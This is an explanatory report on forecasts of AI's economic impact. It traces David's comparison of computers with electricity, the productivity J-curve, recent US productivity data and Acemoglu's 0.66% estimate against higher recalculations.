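# Why many economists expect modest near-term growth from AI

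## Paul David's comparison of computers with electricity

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to economic growth over the next ten years. In 2024, MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66% over the decade, an average of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. In 2023, the investment bank Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade of widespread adoption.

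Part of this gap comes from how much of the economy's work AI can do and how much money it saves there. Part of it is about timing. The usual argument for a slow start comes from a historical comparison between the computer and electric power, which the economic historian Paul David made in 1990.

### What productivity measures

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and the Goldman Sachs forecast refers to this measure. It goes up when people find better ways of working, but also when employers simply give them more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP), which Acemoglu estimated, leaves the extra equipment out. It is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Economists work it out by subtraction, in an exercise known as growth accounting:

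TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth of labour + capital share × growth of capital)

The shares are the fractions of income that go to workers and to the owners of capital. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, hours worked by 1% and the capital stock by 4%, with shares of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital. Labour and capital then account for 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 points, which leaves TFP growth of 1.1%. Labour productivity grows by about 2% (3 − 1), of which 0.9 points come from the extra capital per hour. Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes errors in the other figures, such as output and investment that statisticians miss.

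### Solow's remark and David's answer

In July 1987 Robert Solow, the MIT economist whose work underlies growth accounting, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David estimated that US total factor productivity grew 1.45% a year between 1929 and 1966 but 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989.

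Some economists attributed the productivity slowdown to measurement error, but David found that this could not fully explain it. Even if official price indexes had understated output growth by as much as 1.1 percentage points a year after 1966, and not at all before, a slowdown of about 0.3 points would remain. Others thought people had exaggerated the computer's benefits. Daniel Sichel calculated that hardware and software together added only about 0.26 points a year to output growth between 1987 and 1993, because businesses still owned so little of either. David accepted that Sichel might be right, but this could not explain why TFP growth had collapsed.

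In a short 1990 paper called *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David answered that the transition takes a long time. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, and an observer in 1900 could have made Solow's complaint about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. The microprocessor was about as old in 1990 as central power stations had been in 1900.

Economists now class both computers and electricity as general purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), worry that the label is being used too freely, since some lists run from the waterwheel to the laser. They still apply it to electricity because electric power changed nearly every branch of manufacturing. Such a technology has its full effect on growth only after many other things have changed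 around it, and David thought those changes typically took decades.

### From one large motor to a motor on every machine

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how factories ran before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. More belts ran through holes in the ceilings to reach other floors, and fire could spread through the holes. The shafts turned from morning to night, no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

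The first electric motors did little more than replace steam engines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the mill's existing shafts and belts, giving the owners a more convenient source of power. The next arrangement, group drive, gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Unit drive then gave every machine its own motor, so factories could remove the shafts and belts.

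After that last step, walls no longer had to carry heavy overhead shafting, so factories could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant faster and with less carrying back and forth. They could also shut down one section for repairs or alterations while the rest kept running. Factories saved energy too, but those savings were smaller than the other benefits.

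Devine reproduces figures that show the effect. Output per unit of capital in US manufacturing fell by half between 1879 and 1919, while manufacturers accumulated equipment. Over the next ten years, output per unit of capital rose by about 50%, and output per hour of labour rose by 72%.

### Why it took forty years

According to David, electric motors provided about 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, 11% in 1904, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

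The high price of electricity explains some of the delay. In real terms, the price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the following decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. By then large central stations and regional networks were replacing factories' own generators.

The other obstacle was that the old steam plants still worked. Suppose a steam-driven factory costs $100 to run for each unit of output, while a new electric one costs $80 to run plus $30 to cover the capital spent building it. The owner of the steam factory cannot recover its construction cost, so he compares $100 with $110 and keeps using steam. An owner who has to build anyway compares $110 with the full cost of a new steam factory, say $130, and chooses electricity. The better technology therefore spreads only as fast as old factories wear out or growing firms need new ones.

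Factory owners who did not want to rebuild often added electric motors to the existing drive shafts. This worsened measured productivity for a time, because it increased the capital stock without reorganising production.

Arithmetic also helps explain the late payoff. David showed that a cost-saving technology raises TFP growth the most after it is more than half adopted. In a simple version, a new method is used for a share *s* of production and cuts unit costs by a fraction *g*. Average cost is then 1 − *gs*, and productivity grows at the rate *g* × (the yearly change in *s*) ÷ (1 − *gs*). If the method spreads along the usual S-shaped curve, *s* changes fastest at 50%. The denominator keeps shrinking after that, so productivity growth peaks slightly later, at about 54% for a cost saving of 30%. Factory electrification passed 50% around 1919, just as the productivity surge began.

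### How much of the 1920s surge was electricity?

TFP growth in US manufacturing rose from 0.2% a year in 1909–1919 to 5.3% a year in 1919–1929. According to an unsigned online summary of the 1990 paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, David linked about half of this acceleration, some 2.5 percentage points a year, to the spread of motors that drove machines directly. The estimate comes from a comparison across industries, in which TFP growth accelerated more in those that installed more of these motors. This is a correlation, and industries installing motors may well have been modernising in other ways at the same time.

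David and Wright give a good deal of credit to the labour market. The First World War stopped mass immigration from Europe, and legislation then kept it from resuming. After 1920, the real hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and workers stayed longer, which suited factories where one careless worker could interrupt the whole flow of production. An investment boom also gave firms the chance to build.

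Other countries had the same motors and got different results, as David and Wright's figures for TFP growth in manufacturing show.

| Country | Before the surge | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2% a year (1909–1919) | 5.3% a year (1919–1929) | just under 2% a year (1929–1937) |
| Japan | 2.2% a year (1908–1920) | 4.3% a year (1920–1930) | 2.2% a year (1930–1938) |
| United Kingdom | 0.6% a year (1873–1913) | 1.9% a year (1924–1937) | – |

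The periods do not match exactly, but manufacturing accelerated in all three countries. Britain's gain was by far the smallest, even though its factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright suspect that differences in management experience and schooling explain the gap. Britain and Japan also electrified faster than the United States once they started, because they could copy a finished technology.

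### Does the comparison hold?

Newer research disputes part of David's account. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses US county and industry data from 1890 to 1940 to compare places near early hydroelectric plants with places further away, and energy-intensive industries with those that needed little energy. Where electricity arrived, labour productivity rose quickly and stayed higher, and reorganisation followed soon after. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which covers North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, also finds that factories that electrified outperformed those that did not, and links the delays to power transmission and finance.

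These results are compatible with a late surge in the national figures, because most factories electrified late. But they change the explanation for the delay. If factories gained soon after they got cheap power, the delay came mostly from waiting for that power, and less from managers having to learn how to use it.

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts applies growth accounting to steam in Britain and to electricity and computers in the United States. Computers were already making a relatively large contribution to growth before 1995, so for Crafts the real puzzle is why economists had expected more so soon.

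David's comparison justified saying in 1990 that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but he did not treat it as a forecast. It did not show that a surge had to come, let alone when, and he warned that statistical resemblances between two episodes are usually coincidences. The delay may also be longer for computers than it was for electricity. The owner of a steam-age factory had to decide what to build next when the factory eventually fell apart, but a company's records and routines do not wear out in that way, so the company is not forced to redesign them.

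US labour productivity did surge, growing by roughly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, about twice as fast as in the previous two decades, before slowing again. Computers were part of the reason. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, labour productivity growth in the manufacturing industries that used computers most rose from 2.8% a year before 1973 to 5.7% a year in 1990–1996, while in the rest of manufacturing it fell from 3.1% to 2.6%.

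The productivity surge fits David's account only in part. Companies had at first used many personal computers as terminals for their old mainframes, much as mill owners had attached electric motors to old shafts, and the networks of the 1990s pushed them to reorganise. But computers also began improving much faster. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, the price of chips of a given performance began to fall much more quickly in 1994 and 1995. That raises measured productivity in the industries that make chips and computers, even if no office changes the way it works. The surge began about 25 years after the microprocessor was introduced, compared with nearly 40 years for electricity, and lasted about nine years.

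### AI runs on devices that people already own

One objection to applying this comparison to AI is that people can use a chatbot on a phone or an office computer, without building a power station or a new factory. David answered a similar objection, that computers were spreading and getting cheaper too fast for the comparison with electricity to be useful. He calculated that computers' share of the services businesses got from their equipment grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997, about as fast as the share of factory power from motors driving machines directly had grown between 1899 and 1914 (26.2% a year). In any case, he thought the pace depended on how hard it was to change everything else.

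AI has spread quickly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, three years after the launch of ChatGPT. In another survey, about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work. About 78% of the workforce is employed at firms with AI, because large employers are more likely to adopt it. A regional business survey, republished by Human Progress as *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs*, found that use among service firms rose from 40% in 2025 to more than 60% in 2026.

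Firms that have adopted AI often use it only lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) draws on surveys of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. In the regional survey, use within each firm tends to be limited to a small share of the workers. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), describe adoption at US firms as "widespread but shallow". Their executives do report productivity gains, but the measured gains are smaller than the perceived ones.

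Carollo, Crane and colleagues reach much the same view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly finished in June. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and its effect on economy-wide productivity appears small so far. The researchers still consider AI a general purpose technology and think it will probably have large, lasting effects on productivity.

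The objection is right about access, which may have been the slow part of electrification. If Fiszbein and colleagues are correct, AI has skipped much of the forty-year wait, and firms could see gains soon after they start using it seriously. The executives' answers suggest that most had not reached that point last winter. They were more like the mill at Taftville, which had a new motor in the basement but kept the old shafts overhead. But use among service firms rose by half in a single year, so survey results go out of date quickly.

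## The productivity J-curve and the 2026 statistics

A company that reorganises its work around AI can look less productive while it is doing so. Its staff spend hours designing new processes and learning to use them. Official statistics count those hours as an input but do not count the new processes as output, even though the company will benefit from them for years.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson modelled this problem in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018). New processes, trained staff and much software are intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form. While firms build these assets, measured TFP growth is too low. Later, the assets help produce output that the statistics count. Because the assets themselves went unrecorded, the extra output looks like a rise in TFP, and measured growth is too high. The error starts by falling below zero and later rises above it, roughly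 in the shape of a J.

### A firm that redesigns its work

Take a firm with 100 employees that sells $10 million of services a year. In year 1 it moves ten of them to redesigning how everyone works, and sales fall to $9 million. Suppose the redesign is worth the $1 million of sales the firm gave up for it. In year 2 the ten go back to their old jobs, and the better processes add $200,000 to sales. Hours and equipment stay the same throughout.

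| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working on the redesign | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output | $10 million | $9 million | $10.2 million |
| Value of the redesign (uncounted) | 0 | $1 million | 0 |
| True output | $10 million | $10 million | $10.2 million |
| Change in measured TFP | – | −10% | +13% |
| Change in true TFP | – | 0% | 0% |

True TFP does not change even in year 2, because the extra $200,000 is the return on a $1 million asset, just as it would be if the firm had bought a machine. The firm still produces 2% more per hour worked.

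### The formula for the error

For a whole economy, the model adds hidden investment to output and hidden capital to the inputs. Measured TFP growth minus true TFP growth is then

error = η × (*g*<sub>A</sub> − *g*<sub>I</sub>) + (1 − η) × *s* × *g*<sub>U</sub>

- η is hidden investment as a share of true output. It equals φ*I* ÷ (*Y* + φ*I*), where *Y* is measured output, *I* is the quantity of hidden investment and φ is its price.
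- *g*<sub>A</sub> is measured TFP growth.
- *g*<sub>I</sub> is the growth rate of hidden investment.
- *s* is the income that hidden capital earns, divided by measured output.
- *g*<sub>U</sub> is the growth rate of the stock of hidden capital.

The first term, the missing output, is negative when hidden investment grows faster than measured TFP. The second, the missing input, is positive while the stock of hidden capital is growing.

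Suppose measured TFP grows by 1% a year. Early on, hidden investment is 2% of true output and grows by 40% a year, while the stock of past hidden investment earns 1% of measured output and grows by 30% a year. The error is 0.02 × (1 − 40) + 0.98 × 0.01 × 30, or about −0.5 percentage points a year. Some years later, hidden investment is 3% of true output and grows by 3% a year, while the stock earns 3% of measured output and grows by 10% a year. The error is then 0.03 × (1 − 3) + 0.97 × 0.03 × 10, or about +0.2 percentage points a year.

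### Finding hidden assets in share prices

Nobody records hidden investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from the stock market. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets missing from its accounts. Using data on listed US companies from 1962 to 2017, they found that $1 of ordinary assets was associated with about $1 of market value, while $1 of accumulated research and development was associated with $1.50 to $2.80, depending on what else they took into account.

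They had no similar company data for computers and software, so they assumed that each dollar recorded for these assets corresponded to $10 of market value, based on earlier research that estimated about $12, with a standard error of $4. On this assumption, the published version of the paper (2021) estimates that TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. Most of the difference comes from software. Research and development contributes almost nothing, even though its hidden assets are large, because companies have invested in it steadily for decades and the two errors nearly cancel.

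The 15.9% depends heavily on the assumed $10, and a smaller multiplier gives a smaller correction. The method also relies on investors pricing companies correctly. If they are too optimistic, or if a company is valuable because it has few competitors, the calculation will include hidden assets that do not exist.

The gap between corrected and official TFP levels built up over decades and had already reached 11.3% by the end of 2004. The correction therefore does not explain why productivity growth slowed after that year. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, while corrected growth fell slightly more, from 2.20% to 0.71%.

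The researchers could make only a rough calculation for AI. US GDP grew 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, which was worth about $107 billion of output in 2017. Companies were investing $26–39 billion a year in AI. Hidden investment could explain the whole gap only if companies made $2.70 to $4.10 of it for every dollar they invested in AI. The researchers thought this was plausible for 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release, but not for earlier years, when companies spent much less on AI. They described the effect as small but growing.

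The J-curve is compatible with large gains from AI. It concerns when those gains show up in the statistics, and in the model, a more transformative technology is more likely to look disappointing at first. Brynjolfsson himself is one of the best-known optimists about AI and growth. But weak productivity figures are not evidence for the J-curve, because a technology that achieved very little would produce them too. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from inside firms.

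### The early dip in American factories

For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to survey manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. For businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had people with AI skills, the estimated loss was about 44%, which the researchers do not consider typical.

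Early adopters that survived the dip later grew faster. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2% higher labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with employment growth of 0.8%, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%.

This looks like a J-curve, but the cause is partly different. The ten employees in the example above made something valuable that nobody counted, whereas in these factories half-finished goods piled up, managers bought robots and cut staff, and profits fell. Older plants also dropped effective management routines, which accounts for about half of their TFP loss. McElheran and colleagues conclude that most of the dip was real disruption rather than mismeasurement. The two are hard to separate, because Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson count the cost of installing and adjusting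 to new equipment as intangible investment. But a plant that abandons a good routine has not built an asset, and it has no guarantee of recovering what it lost.

The survey covers AI used to make physical goods, and it was done before generative AI was widely used. A chatbot in an office may cause much less disruption than a new system on a production line.

### Benefits that GDP never records

Some of AI's benefits will never appear in the productivity figures. GDP counts what buyers pay, not what a product is worth to them. If someone uses a free chatbot for a tax return instead of paying an accountant $200, GDP falls by $200, although that person is better off. Economists use the term "consumer surplus" for the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay.

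Unlike hidden investment, consumer surplus doesn't eventually help firms produce things they sell. One of the few estimates of consumer surplus from AI comes from Reimers and Waldfogel's study of book publishing, which the economist Alex Imas cites in a 2026 review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* New releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 and their average quality fell, but readers had more good books to choose from. Reimers and Waldfogel think this could eventually raise consumer surplus from books by 25 to 50%.

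Time saved with AI also doesn't always show up in productivity statistics. If an employee finishes early thanks to AI and takes a longer lunch, they gain free time, but output per recorded hour stays the same.

### Did the harvest begin in 2025?

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that AI's payoff was finally visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He wrote that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". He pointed to revised data showing that employers had added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from a first estimate of 584,000, which meant the economy had kept growing with hardly any more workers. He also said that it would take several more periods of strong growth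 to confirm the trend.

That same weekend Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data."

Official labour productivity figures turned out lower than Brynjolfsson's estimate. The figures for 2021 to 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (March 2026).

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity |
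|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.1% |
| 2022 | −1.5% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.2%, later 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which reprints the Bureau's numbers, gives the later figure for 2025. The gap is partly due to the last quarter of that year. When Brynjolfsson wrote, GDP seemed to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in that quarter. The Bureau first estimated business output growth at 2.6%, then lowered its estimate to 1.5%.

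The most recent figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, but that is the annual rate for a single quarter. Quarterly rates vary widely. The Bureau reported 5.2% for the third quarter of 2025 and 1.8% for the fourth.

Growth of 2.1% is respectable but close to the US average since 1947, and productivity grew faster in 2024 than in 2025. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3*, dates the pickup in productivity growth to the beginning of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT launched. This fits the view of Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

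Some of the productivity growth may simply be a recovery from the bad year of 2022. Growth averaged about 1.4% a year from 2022 to 2025, the same as the decade average that Brynjolfsson used for comparison. Measured from the end of 2019, the average is higher, at 2.2% a year.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, prefers the longer period because it evens out the pandemic's swings. He ranks productivity growth in this business cycle as the second-best since 1973, after the dotcom era. Furman had doubted that AI was showing up in the national data, but Imas reports that he changed his mind in March 2026 and said AI may be contributing. Imas had also been waiting for the gains found in individual firms to reach the national figures. He concluded that month that they were starting to, though he did not consider the matter settled. The data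 that persuaded them showed productivity growth of 2.8% over the four quarters of 2025, which the Bureau has since cut to 2.5%.

### How much of the growth is AI?

Estimates of AI's contribution to productivity vary widely. According to Imas's review, the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that AI added 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025. The St. Louis Fed calculates that generative AI may have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT came out, but this estimate relies on workers' own reports of time saved, which can be badly wrong. In an experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used early-2025 AI tools, but afterwards believed they had been 20% faster.

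The executives' answers in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues fall in between. They imply that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services, and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. If that is right, AI accounted for a noticeable part of last year's growth, but well under half.

Another problem with the idea of a harvest is that most firms still use AI lightly, so they have not yet done much of the reorganising that is supposed to pay off. Rock, who co-wrote the J-curve paper, answers this in the Geekway newsletter's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here* by suggesting that the statistics now reflect the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to appear in them. If so, Brynjolfsson and the Federal Reserve staff could both be right, because the staff paper is mainly about generative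 AI.

But Rock's explanation depends on the older AI having made firms more efficient, and the evidence for that is mixed. Babina and colleagues tracked US firms until 2018. Those that hired more people with AI skills sold more and launched more products, but their sales per worker and TFP did not improve. Brynjolfsson and Rock also have a commercial interest in the question, since they co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses adopt AI.

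Companies' heavy spending on data centres can raise labour productivity by itself, so total factor productivity (TFP) is the better measure of AI's effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* now extends to 2025, so economists can check whether TFP is growing fastest in the industries that use AI most. They will need several years of such data to separate AI's effect from other influences on an industry.

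### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson has a public bet with the economist Robert Gordon, who expects slower growth. Brynjolfsson wins if US labour productivity outside farming and government grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon noted that it had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s.

Brynjolfsson is ahead in the bet. Productivity growth averaged 2.2% a year through the end of 2025, so he needs roughly 1.2% a year from then on to win, and growth has been well above that. But the bet depends only on how fast productivity grows, whatever the reason, and nearly three of its ten years had passed before ChatGPT existed.

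## Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% gain over ten years

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, estimates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI will raise US total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

The journal *Economic Policy* published the paper in 2025. The calculation multiplies four numbers, most of them from other people's research, so anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate the gain. Two economists who did so got a result ten times as large.

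### From single tasks to the whole economy

Acemoglu uses a task-based model that he developed with Pascual Restrepo. It treats production as a set of tasks, each done by labour or by capital, which includes software and AI. Firms choose whichever is cheaper, so when AI can do a task for less than workers can, the firm uses AI and saves the difference.

The saving from automating a task depends on how much cheaper AI is than the worker. Suppose an insurer pays $50 in wages for each claim that an employee handles. The employee loses the work whether AI handles a claim for $20 or $49, but the insurer saves 60% in the first case and only 2% in the second.

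In this model, AI can raise productivity by taking over tasks, helping workers with tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, or making new tasks possible. Acemoglu's estimate covers the first two. He leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already do because generative AI affects different tasks from the ones that robots and older software took over.

To get from tasks to the whole economy, he uses a version of Hulten's theorem:

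TFP gain ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

If some tasks make up 5% of GDP and become 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources. Firms will also rearrange their work to make more use of the cheaper tasks. When the drop in cost is small, this adds almost nothing to the savings, because the firms had already chosen the best mix they could find.

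### Where the four numbers come from

Acemoglu puts the share of tasks exposed to AI at 20%. Eloundou and colleagues had used GPT-4 to help rate how much of each work task AI could do. Acemoglu combined these ratings by occupation and weighted each occupation by its share of US wages.

An exposed task is one that AI could do or speed up, whether or not using it saves money. Acemoglu took the share of tasks where it does from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. They compared the cost of a system for each task with the wages it would save. In a small bakery, for example, a camera could check the ingredients for spoilage, but the bakers spend only about $14,000 worth of time a year on this, far less than the system would cost. AI was worth using in 23% of all the vision tasks.

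The 27% labour cost saving is the average from two studies. Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing assignments and let half use ChatGPT, which cut their time by 40%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed customer service staff at a US company as it introduced an AI tool that suggested replies, and found they resolved 14% more problems per hour.

Labour is only part of what production costs. Acemoglu used industry data to put its share at 53.5% in the activities AI affects, so a 27% saving on labour is a 14.4% saving overall. Altogether:

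0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

In the 0.66% estimate, AI affects tasks worth 4.6% of GDP and makes them 14.4% cheaper. An April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave a gain of 0.71%, which is the formula's result with a labour share of 57%.

### Higher and lower versions

Acemoglu also tried other inputs to his estimate. Peng and colleagues found that programmers finished a coding exercise 55.8% faster with AI. Adding their result to the average raises the labour saving to about 37% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%. Assuming that computing gets cheaper, so that AI becomes cost-effective in more tasks, also gives a TFP gain of about 0.9%.

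Acemoglu thinks the true gain is probably lower, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with a clear goal and an outcome that anyone can check. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder because the right answer depends on the patient's circumstances, and an AI model learns mostly by imitating doctors, who may be wrong themselves. Acemoglu classed at most 73% of exposed tasks as easy and assumed that AI saves a quarter as much on the rest. This multiplies the gain by 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 0.8, and brings it below 0.53%. He describes these assumptions as speculative.

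GDP should rise by more than TFP, because firms will also invest in new equipment. If the capital stock grows in line with productivity, GDP is 0.93 to 1.16% higher after ten years. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, the increase is 1.4 to 1.56%. The extra GDP overstates how much better off people are, because they have to consume less to pay for the investment.

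### Do the inputs still hold?

The 23% figure is easy to criticise because it comes from computer vision alone. The true share for text-based work is probably higher, since staff can use the same chatbot to draft letters and summarise reports, whereas a company often has to build a vision system for a single purpose. Acemoglu used the figure because the exposure ratings contain no information about costs or timing, and Svanberg and colleagues had worked out both for vision.

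But it may take firms a long time to reach that share. Executives spent 1.5 hours a week using AI last winter, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. That is close to Acemoglu's 4.6%, though three years after ChatGPT's launch rather than ten. The comparison is loose, because time spent using AI is not the same as the share of work it affects.

The savings were measured with tools from 2023 or earlier, and today's models are far more capable. Acemoglu responds that experiments on well-defined tasks overstate what AI does in ordinary work. Studies of programming offer some support for this. Coders were much faster with AI in Peng's exercise but slower in METR's experiment, which used real projects, though the tools in METR's experiment are now out of date too.

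Even if AI did all the labour in the affected tasks at no cost, the formula would give a gain of only 2.5% over ten years, because those tasks make up so little of the economy. A much larger estimate would require AI to affect a much larger share of tasks.

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes, and many people expect AI's effects to be large. With Acemoglu's inputs, the error is small. In the textbook case where each task keeps a constant share of total spending, the exact gain is 0.72% instead of 0.66%. The approximation becomes unreliable if AI takes over a large part of all work, and the result then depends on how much the remaining tasks limit output.

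### New tasks

The estimate's most serious omission is new tasks, which in Acemoglu's framework include reorganising production in ways that raise productivity. Factories did this once they had removed their line shafts. Applying Acemoglu's formula to electricity in 1900, counting only the cheaper power, would have missed most of the gain.

*Can AI tools be pro-worker?* (Conversable Economist, 2026) gives a smaller example from its writer's work as a journal editor. Before the internet, the editor had to walk to the library to look up an article that an author had cited. Now the editor can look up articles from a desk, and so checks many more of them. Part of the benefit is this extra checking, which nobody would have counted as a saving on the old way of working.

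Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could raise productivity much more than automation does. He left them out of the estimate because he saw little sign that AI companies were trying to create them, and because some new tasks will be harmful, such as deepfakes and online manipulation. He illustrates the harm with social media research that found a platform could earn about $53 a month from each user while leaving people $19 worse off. On similar assumptions, AI could appear to raise GDP by 2% while reducing welfare by 0.72%.

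Acemoglu's 0.66% is an estimate of what AI will save on the work people do today. It reasonably leaves out tasks that nobody has invented yet, so it isn't an upper limit on what AI could add.

### AI-driven science

Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI will speed up science. He wrote in 2024 that large advances of this kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that a paper about AI's whole economic impact needs more than one sentence on the subject.

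That judgement already looks wrong in mathematics. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude in November 2026. The problem had been open since 1859. A month earlier, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve efficiently.

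Such results may not affect GDP by 2034. Some, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, can't be sold. Discoveries with obvious uses also take time. A new drug needs years of clinical trials, and a new material has to work in the laboratory before a factory can make it. Adoption is then slow, as David described. Software is the most likely exception, since companies can install a better algorithm on machines they already own. If AI research makes AI cheaper, more tasks will be worth handing over to it, which could raise Acemoglu's 23% within a few years.

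Acemoglu's decision to leave science out of his ten-year estimate may turn out to be roughly right, although the reason he gave has not held up.

### The same formula with other numbers

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center, where Acemoglu is one of the directors, shows the two calculations side by side on its page *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The page, updated in November 2026, also lets visitors enter their own numbers.

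| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |

No single input accounts for the gap. Three moderately higher numbers multiply into a very different answer.

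The 60% figure has the biggest effect on the estimate and the weakest support. It comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated occupations by the abilities they require rather than by their tasks. An occupation can rely on abilities that AI has and still include plenty of work that AI cannot do. They also did not measure shares of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the figure would be similar. A task-based study that Aghion and Bunel also cite found 18.5% for rich countries, close to Acemoglu's number. With 20% in place of 60%, Aghion and Bunel's estimate falls to 2.3%.

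The 50% is easier to defend. Svanberg and colleagues had projected how the 23% would rise as AI got cheaper, and Aghion and Bunel used the projection in which computing costs fall by 22% a year, as they have in recent years. If costs halved every year, AI would be cost-effective in about 80% of exposed tasks after ten years. These projections are still for computer vision, but using the 23% means holding costs constant for a decade, which is hard to justify.

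To estimate the labour saving, they include the programming experiment that Acemoglu left out, and they use 25% for the customer service staff, whose gains had grown to about that level after a few months with the tool. The average of 55.8%, 40% and 25% is about 40%. The labour share of 57% matches Acemoglu's early draft.

Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by using the lowest and then the highest value they found for every input. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range. They also calculate that AI would add 0.8 points a year to productivity growth if it had the same effect as computers did in the United States after 1995, and 1.3 points if it had the same effect as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s. These figures assume that AI is comparable to those technologies, which is the point in dispute.

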